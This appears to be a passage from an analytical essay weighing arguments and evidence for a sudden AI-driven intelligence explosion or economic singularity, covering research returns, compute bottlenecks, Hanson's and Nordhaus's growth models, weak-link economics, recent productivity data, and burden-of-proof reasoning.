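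These forecasts rest on weak data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. In all three areas, the estimates are highly uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Research effort and progress are hard to measure. Computing power also grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress credited to people may be due to their computers. The two Forethought papers are also not independent, since both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues.

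Even with better data, some uncertainty would remain. Ord points out that a singularity depends on how returns behave at every later level of ability, so a ratio measured over a limited period is only modest evidence about what follows. Small measurement errors also lead to very different forecasts when the ratio is near the threshold for runaway improvement.

Thorstad argues that past research generally supports the sceptics, because good ideas nearly always become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He adds that AI researchers would face the same difficulty as human ones, since it comes from the problems themselves.

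The equation already allows for this through *β*, so the dispute is about how fast ideas get harder to find. In Thorstad's own figures for Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. The transistor count therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. That would have been far above the threshold if researchers had become more productive in step with their chips, so falling research productivity cannot rule out an explosion. The figures are not evidence that one will happen, though, because researchers' productivity did not keep pace with their chips, and chips also take years to develop and manufacture.

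### Computing power and other bottlenecks

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. AI might do all the thinking in AI research and still have to wait for experiments to finish on a limited number of computers.

How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. In a standard formula that gives both equal weight, multiplying labour by a thousand while computing power stays fixed raises research output 266-fold if the elasticity is 2, but slightly less than doubles it if the elasticity is 0.5.

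Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, computing power and labour were substitutes. In a second model, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems on the assumption that researchers need experiments close to that scale, they were complements. The same data therefore support an explosion or count heavily against one, depending on whether small experiments are good enough. The data also come from a period in which no company's research labour suddenly rose a thousandfold.

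Eth and Davidson acknowledge that training a system from scratch takes months and that experiments can require a lot of computing power, but they see ways around both problems. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for training runs and experiments in the past, so the same computers could run more of them, and faster. This works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. If the experiments have to grow as fast as the algorithms improve, the same computers can't run any more of them than before.

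Two papers from 2026 separate the bottlenecks more carefully. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes improvements that let AI do more research with the same computing power from improvements that let it take over tasks only people could do. The second kind matters because human work can be a bottleneck too. If people's share of the work shrinks from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the greatest possible speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. This is a good reply to Thorstad on labour, because the slow tenth in his argument could shrink. But the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

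*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes those shortages, along with shortages of data and of computing power to run the AI researchers themselves. Any of them could weaken the link between a more capable AI and faster research. A company might therefore be above the threshold when it first automates its research but fall below it once it has many AI researchers and too few computers for their experiments.

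Thorstad also objects that energy and materials are limited. Those limits will stop any explosion eventually, but not necessarily early. Finally, he cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. In chess and Go, that result depends on the usual measure of players' strength, the Elo rating, which is logarithmic. A rating 400 points higher means ten times better odds of winning, so, as Ord notes, a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds.

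A singularity would still appear on a logarithmic scale, however, because the logarithm of an infinite quantity is also infinite. Thorstad's evidence therefore doesn't establish that returns are too low for an explosion, but it gives advocates more reason to explain what a machine that scores higher on their measure of intelligence could do.

### What AI research shows so far

This work gives the best answer yet to the critics' second question, about what changes at the threshold. Once AI does most of the research, the amount of research labour grows as the research produces results, and no longer depends mainly on how many people companies hire. The answer to the first question, about which quantity would jump, is precise but narrow, because the equations describe only efficiency. Ord warns that even with unlimited computing power, an AI might be poor at tasks whose results are hard to check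 automatically.

The third question, why the change would be so large and fast, has only a conditional answer, because nobody knows the returns, the shortest possible generation time or the strength of the bottlenecks. Crossing the threshold would also make the growth curve steeper without causing an immediate jump. To get evidence beforehand, Ord proposes measuring generation times and suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report them. Increases in the share of research that AI can do and in the resulting rate of progress would also be useful signs.

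Researchers have begun to measure the first of these other signs. In the TasteVal tests, models designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best models ten months earlier would have been only about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts.

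This skill affects the computing bottleneck. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes the ability to choose good experiments as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who chooses well needs fewer experiments. If the TasteVal result holds for AI research generally, a company with a fixed number of computers could learn about as much as one with 2.3 times as many that relied on the best human experts. But eight tasks are a small sample, and real projects also require researchers to decide which problems are worth working on.

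Models seem much weaker at judging whole projects. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, a model reads 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and predicts which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60 per cent at its highest effort setting, against 50 for guessing. With only 92 pairs, that score is barely distinguishable from luck. Because the benchmark measures agreement with people, a model with better judgment than theirs could also score badly.

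Neither test measures *λ*/*β*, which also depends on how much faster AI improves as a result of the extra research. The record shows little sign of a runaway process so far. AI took on more and more of the leading companies' research between September 2024 and June 2026, yet the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose in nearly a straight line. The extra help may only have offset the growing difficulty of the problems. It may also have been too small to notice until recently, in which case Claude Fable 5.2's score in November, five months ahead of the trend, could be an early effect.

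## What would make a whole economy speed up

AI research could become much faster while farming, building and nursing changed little. A forecaster who expects explosive growth in the whole economy therefore needs a further argument. Hanson's 1998 essay "Is a singularity just around the corner?" tries to set out what that argument would have to contain, using a simple economic model to show which quantities would have to change and by how much.

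### Hanson's model of investment

In the model, growth depends on a market for investment. Capital is anything that helps make what people want, including machines and skills, and people can also use it to make more capital. Technology determines which investment projects are possible and how well they pay. Human nature determines the return people require to save instead of spend.

Hanson writes this as four equations:

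*A* = *A*(*s*)

*r* = *iA*

*r* = *p* + *ag*

*g* + *n* = *sA*

People put a fraction *s* of capital into making more capital, and *A* is the yearly return on the worst project they undertake when they invest that much. Investors keep a fraction *i* of the return, which leaves them with *r*, and the rest goes to others, such as competitors who copy a new product. Savers want a return of at least *p* because they are impatient, and they want more if they expect to be richer later. So *r* also rises with *g*, the growth of consumption per person, and *a* measures how strongly *r* responds to *g*. Population grows at the rate *n*.

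Combining the last three equations gives

*A* = (*p* − *an*) / (*i* − *as*)

*g* = *sA* − *n*

In 1995 the population was growing at 1.4 per cent a year. Hanson takes 3 per cent for *p* and 1 for *a* as standard values, and somewhat arbitrarily sets *i* at 0.5. If *s* is 0.34, then *A* is 1.6/0.16, or 10 per cent, and *g* is 3.4 − 1.4, or 2 per cent. That matches the recorded growth, but this is not evidence for the model, because Hanson calculated *s* from the recorded growth. The table shows what happens if *s* rises and the other values stay the same.

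| Share of capital invested, *s* | Total return, *A* | Investors' return, *r* | Growth per person, *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 0.45 | 32% | 16% | 13% |
| 0.48 | 80% | 40% | 37% |
| 0.49 | 160% | 80% | 77% |

Growth explodes as the level of investment, *s*, approaches 0.5, where *i* − *as* reaches zero. At lower levels, returns hardly change as *s* rises. Hanson estimates that *s* doubled from 0.17 to 0.34 between 1825 and 1995, while the total return rose only from 8 to 10 per cent.

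The table shows the returns savers would demand, but technology would still have to make them possible. For total output to grow by 30 per cent a year, Davidson's definition of explosive growth, even the worst project undertaken would have to return about 63 per cent a year. Investments must also, on balance, benefit people other than the investors. If *i* were 1 or more, *s* could not get high enough for explosive growth, because nobody can invest more than all the available capital.

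### Races and bottlenecks

Hanson argues that if people see a technology coming, it can make a moderate number of projects far more productive without changing the growth rate at all, because investors race to be first. Suppose investors require a return of 5 per cent, and a project becomes more profitable every year as technology improves. Anyone who waits until it would pay 20 per cent will find that a rival started when it was expected to pay 5. Microsoft's control of PC operating systems gave it many very attractive investments, but companies had earlier competed for that control, and the prospect of such profits made them spend more on competing.

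This argument depends on foresight and open competition. It would not apply to a surprise like the discovery of high-temperature superconductors, or to a technology that only one group could use, such as the self-sufficient nanofactories in Yudkowsky's scenario.

Bottlenecks are the other obstacle. Most production needs land, energy, materials, several kinds of skilled work, distribution and official approval, so making one of them nearly free does little to lower the price of the final product. If power stations produced electricity at almost no cost, consumers would still pay for transmission, which according to Hanson made up most of the price. When computers became cheap, companies were still short of people who understood both computers and the business. Hanson discounts nanotechnology for the same reason, since manufacturing is a small part of GDP.

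He concludes that a technology can cause very fast growth only if it greatly raises the return on the worst project anyone still undertakes. Such marginal projects exist in every industry, so the technology would have to improve almost every kind of capital. This condition is much more specific than "a big effect", and it explains why computers could improve so quickly for decades while the economy grew at its usual rate.

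Billy Brown objected in 1999 that economic growth is a poor measure of human benefit. He argued that if nanotechnology cut the price of a car to a few pennies, people would be vastly better off even if official output rose only modestly. Brown withdrew the objection after Hanson replied that a rapid fall in the price of most goods would certainly appear as rapid growth, and that the dispute was about how fast prices would fall.

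Hanson also used the model to forecast that investment would reach its limit around 2150 if it kept rising at the pace that had taken it from 34 per cent of that limit in 1825 to 68 per cent in 1995. Bostrom pointed out that, without the very crude figure for 1750, the trend rested on three data points. He added that people might have saved more because wars, plagues and greedy monarchs had become less of a threat to their savings. Hanson conceded that the extrapolation was problematic and said he did not expect better data to support a straight line.

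### Hanson's own sudden transition

By 2008 Hanson was predicting a sudden change himself. His IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* divides economic history into eras of steady growth, each with a far faster growth rate than the one before.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
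| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |
| Next era, if the pattern continues | 3 weeks to 3 months | 60 to 250 times |

The essay gives the last doubling time as a week to a month. The times in the table are longer because they come from dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60. Hanson expects that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth.

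The critics' questions are as hard to answer for this forecast as for Vinge's. Hanson acknowledges that nobody knows precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution arose, so we cannot tell from the pattern what would cause another transition. The pattern also contains only two speed-ups. Even if a third comes from the same kind of process as those two, there is only a one in three chance that it will fall between them. Hanson suggests that there may have been two earlier transitions, but these involve the size of brains and of the universe rather than economies, and he calls them very speculative.

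Hanson's reasoning about dates is weaker still. The hunting economy doubled nine times, the farming economy seven times and the industrial economy ten times so far. Hanson infers that the next transition may be overdue, if eras last for a similar number of doublings "for some as yet unknown reason". If the industrial era instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the transition would come around 2075. This argument would not have persuaded Hanson if an advocate had made it for nanotechnology.

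The eras are still evidence that the growth rate can change enormously. Anyone in 1500 who extended the trend of the farming era would have been badly wrong about the next five centuries. This is a reason to take claims of another transition seriously, but anyone who makes one still has to identify a cause.

Hanson does propose one, which is cheap machine labour. He thought the likeliest source was whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as the original would. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and nearly every project needs workers. Machines that could replace them would therefore raise returns throughout the economy, as his 1998 model requires. He gives three reasons why growth would speed up:

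- Factories could make new workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, which could double or quadruple the growth rate.
- The cost of a worker would fall as quickly as the cost of computing.
- A larger computer industry would improve computers faster.

None of these reasons requires machines that make themselves more intelligent.

Hanson also explains why the change might be abrupt. He pictures jobs as a landscape, with the ones people do best on high ground and a rising sea covering those that machines do better. If many jobs lie on a wide plateau, a small further rise floods them all. Emulations would have roughly human abilities at most tasks, so they might become cheaper than people in many jobs at about the same time.

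This is a plausible threshold, but it supports a smaller change than the historical pattern does. In a 2001 model with cautious assumptions, Hanson found that growth would rise from 4.3 per cent a year to about the rate at which computers were improving, which was then about 40 per cent. At that rate the economy doubles in about two years rather than a few weeks. The plateau also fits emulations better than today's AI, whose uneven abilities make a gradual rise more likely.

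Davidson links machine labour to a feedback between output, population and technology that may have caused earlier acceleration, like the one in Kremer's model. The feedback ended when rising output stopped producing more people. If capital could do the work of labour, output would again add to every input that production needs. This explanation is more useful to a forecaster than the list of eras because it identifies why the feedback ended and what would restart it.

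### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs that an economic singularity, which he defines as growth of more than 20 per cent a year, is already under way. He estimates that the cost of computing fell by 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. But he argues that this alone implies nothing about the economy, because people cannot eat electronic output, and production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information.

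In Nordhaus's model, long-run growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital, such as computers and software, and other inputs. Growth keeps rising if the elasticity is above 1, because businesses rely more and more on the input that is improving fastest. If it is below 1, progress in computing eventually becomes irrelevant to growth. Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that became 10 per cent more productive every year. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years, although technology had improved at the same rate throughout. His singularity is therefore an acceleration without a jump, which people could watch for decades.

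He derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since adopted three of them for a regularly updated set of twelve indicators. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* compares each indicator with its behaviour before 2020 and grades the result as contradictory, neutral, mild or strong evidence of a transformation.

| Expected sign | Nordhaus | Stanford, July 2026 |
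|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Left out |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but about a century away | Strong |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Left out |
| Information makes up a rising share of capital | Yes, but over a century away | Two mild indicators, one strong |
| Productivity is surging outside information technology, a sign of gains that official figures miss | No | Left out |

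In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson praised the paper as "a good standard for future efforts" and asked whether anyone had a simple model of a singularity that fitted the data better. The tests have weaknesses. The Stanford group left out the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. It could rise if companies built up machines before those machines produced much, or fall if each unit of capital produced more and more, as might happen in a fully automated economy. Nordhaus's dates also assume that slow trends will continue in a straight line. If Hanson's plateau exists, all six signs could look unremarkable until just before machines became good enough to replace most workers.

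Of the twelve Stanford indicators, two show strong evidence of transformation, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. The group sees no decisive evidence. The two strong results are for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of business assets. Both continue long upward trends, which the method counts as evidence, so a strong grade doesn't necessarily mean that anything has sped up.

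Real interest rates, which the group grades as mild evidence, are a more direct guide to what investors expect. In Hanson's equation for savers, people who expected their consumption to grow by 10 per cent a year would want a return of about 13 per cent. Rates are elevated but still within their historical range. Investors either do not expect explosive growth in the next decade or have not acted on that expectation, and they could be wrong.

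### Weak links

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed the idea of bottlenecks into a model of AI and growth. They treated production as a set of tasks that are all necessary, so the tasks that improve slowly hold back the rest. In their model, growth can still explode if AI completely automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

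Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is *σ*, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP. With *σ* at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only 2 per cent. The table uses a *σ* of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

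| Share of GDP with infinite productivity | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times |
| 33% (roughly all cognitive work) | 1.19 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times |
| 99.9% | 19 times |
| 100% | No limit |

In the formula, everyone whose work the machines have taken over stays idle, and output rises by 19 per cent. If the resources released from cognitive work were just as productive in the remaining tasks, output would rise by almost 80 per cent. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the gain would probably lie between the two.

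The table also supports the advocates in one respect. Weak links limit the gains from early automation and concentrate them at the end, so an economy that automated its last few tasks quickly could grow explosively after decades of modest progress. The weak-link argument is therefore strong against anyone who expects a jump when AI masters one field, such as programming, but much weaker against someone who can explain why the last tasks would soon follow.

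Jones and Tonetti simulated how long that might take. In one version, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the paper's estimate for American business since 1950. Growth in income per person then rises from 2 to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower version, it makes no visible difference for 75 years whether machines will eventually be able to do every task or only 97 per cent of them, so for decades economists might be unable to tell from the statistics whether growth will ever explode.

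These results depend heavily on an estimate of how quickly businesses automated tasks in the past. Jones and Tonetti obtained this estimate, which they call a "heroic measurement", by asking ChatGPT's research tool. If the true rate was half their estimate, the estimated 3.6-point advantage of machines falls to 0.1.

Critics mostly dispute the timetable. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones, because it predicts earlier automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The history of automation by tractors and spreadsheets cannot settle the dispute if AI can learn new tasks much faster than engineers could build machines for them. But advocates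 have no comparable measurement of how quickly AI will take over the hardest tasks, many of which are physical.

### Growth and productivity in 2025 and 2026

American productivity has improved, though not dramatically. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming rose by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 per cent since 1947. In the third quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, but the bureau's preliminary estimate was 3.6 per cent, and single quarters often vary this much. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The fall is in the direction expected under Nordhaus's test, although he warned that economists did not understand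 why capital's share had been rising.

AI probably explains little of the improvement so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that productivity growth mostly picked up before generative AI spread, and that most companies use AI lightly or not at all. AI's clearest effects are on investment and prices. Spending on data centres has surged, and the prices of memory chips and other inputs have risen enough to push up overall inflation. Given Hanson's bottlenecks, we would expect such price rises when one part of the economy tries to grow much faster than its suppliers.

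Executives give a similar account in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. They answered in early 2026 at the latest, before the most capable current models came out, and they may be poor judges of a technology they themselves used for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

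Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on productivity vary widely, even when the method is the same. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers that used the same formula with different assumptions. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected about 0.7. Even the higher figure is far below what an economic singularity would require.

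The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's productivity growth since the arrival of generative AI has been well above both its own past rate and the rate for the whole economy. But Hanson's model and the weak-link argument both imply that the industries to watch are those furthest behind. In manufacturing, output per hour has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year since late 2019, and it fell slightly over the past year.

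## Who has to prove what

Nobody has measured how quickly AI will take over the hardest tasks, or how steeply the returns to AI research will diminish. Whether these gaps count against a forecast of sudden change depends on the burden of proof, meaning how much evidence a claim needs before people should accept it.

### Why critics ask for a cause

Thorstad starts from the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, meaning that it should seem unlikely before anyone looks at the particular evidence for it. In his view, the singularity hypothesis is extraordinary because it requires machine intelligence to keep growing exponentially or faster through several orders of magnitude. Many quantities grow that quickly for a while and then slow down.

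Thorstad applies this standard to one of Chalmers's arguments. To support the thesis that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that the difference in their design abilities was fairly small, but that Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it cannot show that the same relation would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

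The claim Thorstad disputes is hard to establish because it combines long acceleration with machines far more intelligent than humans. A forecaster who predicts only a large jump in one measure makes a less extraordinary claim and needs less evidence.

Hanson gave a different reason for caution in "Test Near, Apply Far", a post from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He thought it "way too easy" to invent new theories, so people should test a theory on subjects they know well before they apply it to distant ones. An astronomer who explains vast empty regions of space by proposing a new kind of matter should first look for that matter nearby. By the same rule, someone with a theory of runaway self-improvement should first show that it explains familiar cases, such as Engelbart's tools or the history of chip design.

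### The burden in probabilities

Bayes' rule turns these demands into arithmetic. The odds of a jump after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio:

chance of seeing the evidence if a jump is coming / chance of seeing it if no jump is coming

AI Impacts' survey of past trends suggests a starting probability of about 1 per cent for a large jump in a given trend over the next decade. Suppose that 90 per cent of trends accelerate before a jump, but 75 per cent of trends with no jump ahead also accelerate. Acceleration is then 1.2 times as common before a jump, so finding that a trend is accelerating raises the probability from 1 to 1.2 per cent. A longer record of acceleration would help only if such records were rarer among trends that never jump.

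The table compares this with stronger kinds of evidence. The percentages are invented, and each row starts again from 1 per cent.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if a jump is coming | Chance of seeing it if not | Ratio | Probability of a jump afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accelerating trend | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| A plausible cause | 80% | 20% | 4 | 3.9% |
| A cause that has passed tests on familiar cases | 60% | 2% | 30 | 23% |
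| A tested cause, and measurements that place the threshold within the decade | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 91% |

Hanson's complaint explains why a plausible cause is weak evidence by itself. People can think of plausible causes for many jumps that never happen. A theory is more credible if it has passed tests on familiar cases, because most false theories fail them. Fermi's group had the strongest kind of evidence because it measured the pile as it grew.

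How much evidence an advocate needs also depends on how much the advocate claims. If the probability of a jump starts at 1 per cent, raising it above 50 per cent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio above 99, while raising it to 5 per cent takes a ratio of just over 5. A critic who demands a measured threshold in both cases asks too much of the advocate who claims only 5 per cent.

However, advocates can multiply the likelihood ratios for several weak pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent. Faster chips and rising AI test scores are not fully independent, because AI developers used the faster chips to get the higher scores.

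### Continuity needs reasons too

Yudkowsky objected in the debate that critics also invent convenient theories. He said one of their "fairy tales" was a law of diminishing returns with exactly the right strength to produce a smooth takeoff.

Large jumps are rare, which gives critics one reason for doubt that requires no theory. But this supports only the broad prediction that no large jump will occur, and forecasters who choose a particular smooth curve need separate evidence for it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, give the example of Modis, who fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent. Adoption in the United States has since reached about 92 per cent. Modis had presented the figure as notional, but he relied on the same curve to argue that Kurzweil's acceleration would soon end.

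Yudkowsky also questioned whether testing a theory on familiar cases settles as much as Hanson thought, because several theories can fit the same history. The growth in computing power described by Moore's law might depend on time, on the money invested in chips or on how much thinking researchers do. All three have increased together, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which one matters. Theories based on each would give very different forecasts once computers did the research.

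Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether Moore's law would have continued at the same pace if computers had been able, from 1970 onwards, to run a researcher as capable as a person at human speed. Hanson pointed to one of his own economic models, in which machines do the work of people. Yudkowsky objected that the machine workers in it became cheaper and more numerous but never thought faster than people. Hanson answered that economists' simplest models combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into a single quantity of labour. Yudkowsky thought this was a serious mistake, because a hundred times as many people cannot do what the original number could do in a hundred times as long.

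The exchange shows that Hanson's rule is hard to apply evenly. His model used standard parts, but nobody had tested those parts on researchers who get faster as their own computers do. Both men were applying ideas from familiar cases to an unfamiliar one, and Yudkowsky was right to ask for a criterion that could count against either of them. Hanson could still say that economists had spent decades comparing his kind of model with data, while Yudkowsky's theory was new.

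### Several routes to a jump

An advocate need not rely on a single cause. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, lists three reasons to expect a hard takeoff:

- Computers might take over the research that improves computers.
- Human brains are very similar to chimpanzee brains but far more powerful, so a small improvement in design might have a huge effect.
- An AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware, whereas the human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's.

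Any one of these could be enough even if the other two were wrong. Yudkowsky thinks people undervalue such arguments because they sound indecisive. He quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who observed that lawyers seldom tell a jury that the defendant committed the murder out of greed, jealousy or revenge, although the defendant is more likely to have had one of those three motives than any particular one of them.

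If three independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of producing a jump, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. The calculation changes if the routes share an assumption. Suppose the assumption has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and each route works half the time if it is true and never if it is false. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance, but the chance that at least one works cannot exceed 20 per cent.

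| Number of routes, each with a 10% chance | Chance of at least one jump if the routes are independent | Chance if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 18% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |

Yudkowsky's three routes appear to share an assumption of this kind. Faster research, a better design and more hardware would each cause a very large jump only if additional thinking continued to bring large returns. Self-copying nanofactories would depend less on this assumption, except that Yudkowsky expected an AI to design them.

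The 10 per cent also needs a justification. If each of three independent routes has only the 1 per cent chance suggested by past trends, the total is about 3 per cent.

The political scientists Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect artificial general intelligence to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it probable. Weak skeptics make their own long-term forecasts using different curves, while strong skeptics doubt that such forecasts mean much.

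According to Fisher and Severini, transformationalists have a heavy burden because they must defend several claims at once: that intelligence without a biological body is possible and people could recognise it, that the pattern of history will stay much the same, and that technology will continue to progress exponentially. If these are treated as three independent claims, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 51 per cent. A prediction of *sudden* change adds a fourth claim, which at the same odds would lower the chance to 41 per cent.

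But not all of these claims are necessary. A company could profit from a machine that did its research whether or not philosophers agreed that it was intelligent, and AI could transform society while most other technologies slowed down. A critic can make almost any forecast look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, and an advocate can make one look likely by listing enough routes to it. Fisher and Severini's argument is strongest against people who call the outcome inevitable, because they have to be certain of every step.

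### Causes that nobody can name yet

When Vinge first wrote about the singularity in 1983, he was more certain that it would happen than how it would happen. Fisher and Severini report that he thought the technical processes behind it could not yet be predicted and were "not important". Hanson's demand for a specific cause rules out this position.

Some real cases support it, such as high-temperature superconductors. Yudkowsky raised a more awkward case in reply to "Test Near, Apply Far". He asked how Hanson would have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only ideas that someone could have tested before humans appeared. Hanson admitted that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict them reasonably well. His rule could therefore fail for an event very like the one in dispute.

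But a low starting probability already allows somewhat for unknown causes. AI Impacts counted jumps whether or not anyone could have explained them in advance, so its figure of 1 per cent per decade includes surprises like the superconductors. A forecaster who cannot name a cause can defend a probability of about that size, but not 50 per cent. Such a forecaster also has no reason to expect the jump in one decade rather than another, whereas Vinge expected the singularity within about thirty years.

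### Choosing what to compare AI with

Forecasters can disagree about the starting probability because it depends on which earlier cases they count. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky suggests that people who find a forecast "too wild" to believe usually have in mind a simple comparison that makes it look unlikely. If a founder says that a new company will be the next Google, for example, they think of all the founders who said the same and were wrong.

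One such comparison is with other centuries. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on the definition. If their future is as long as their past, a century picked at random has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky gives the present century a 15 to 30 per cent chance. He replies that the present is not a random pick, because for most of the past there were few people and hardly any technological progress. If we instead assume a 10 per cent chance that humanity will found a stable civilisation across the galaxy within the next hundred centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. He acknowledges that other evidence would still have to account for a roughly hundredfold gap.

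Another comparison uses only how long people have been trying to build such an AI. Under a classic rule for events that have never happened, the chance of success within the next *m* years after *n* years of failure is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If researchers began in 1956 and had failed for 65 years by 2021, the chance of success by 2036 was 15/81, or about 19 per cent. If they had been trying for 2,000 years, it would have been 0.7 per cent. Open Philanthropy, the funder that Karnofsky then helped to run, commissioned a more careful version of this calculation, which gave best guesses of 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. The starting date matters less if one counts researchers' time or computing power instead of years, because so much of both is recent.

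These figures are a good answer to the claim that decades of failure make human-level AI very unlikely. They do not show that its arrival would be sudden, since it could arrive in 2036 at the end of a smooth trend.

The choice of comparison can matter even more for a sudden change. Hanson's history of economic growth contains two transitions, to farming and to industry, in a little over two million years. If we count by years, the chance of another transition in a given decade is about 0.001 per cent. But the economy doubled about 26 times over that period, and it now doubles roughly every 15 years. If we count by doublings, the chance is about 5 per cent. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if a transition is coming than if it isn't would raise the lower figure to 0.1 per cent and the higher one to 84 per cent. Two people who agree about all the evidence could therefore make very different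 forecasts.

Yudkowsky's idea of an "antiprediction" has the same weakness. He argued that some startling forecasts are only statements of ignorance, like telling someone they will not win the lottery. The interval between a week and a century is narrow, he reasoned, on a scale that runs from the Planck time, the shortest time in physics, to the age of the universe. An AI that improved itself rapidly at all would therefore probably take less than a week or more than a century, and in the slow case a faster AI would overtake it. A reader replied in *An AI might go from infrahuman to transhuman in less than a week?* that ignorance supports only the either-or statement, and that choosing "less than a week" requires further evidence.

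The scale is also a poor guide to how long research takes. More than half of it covers times too short for a processor in Yudkowsky's example to complete one operation. Yudkowsky himself called this a naive version of the argument.

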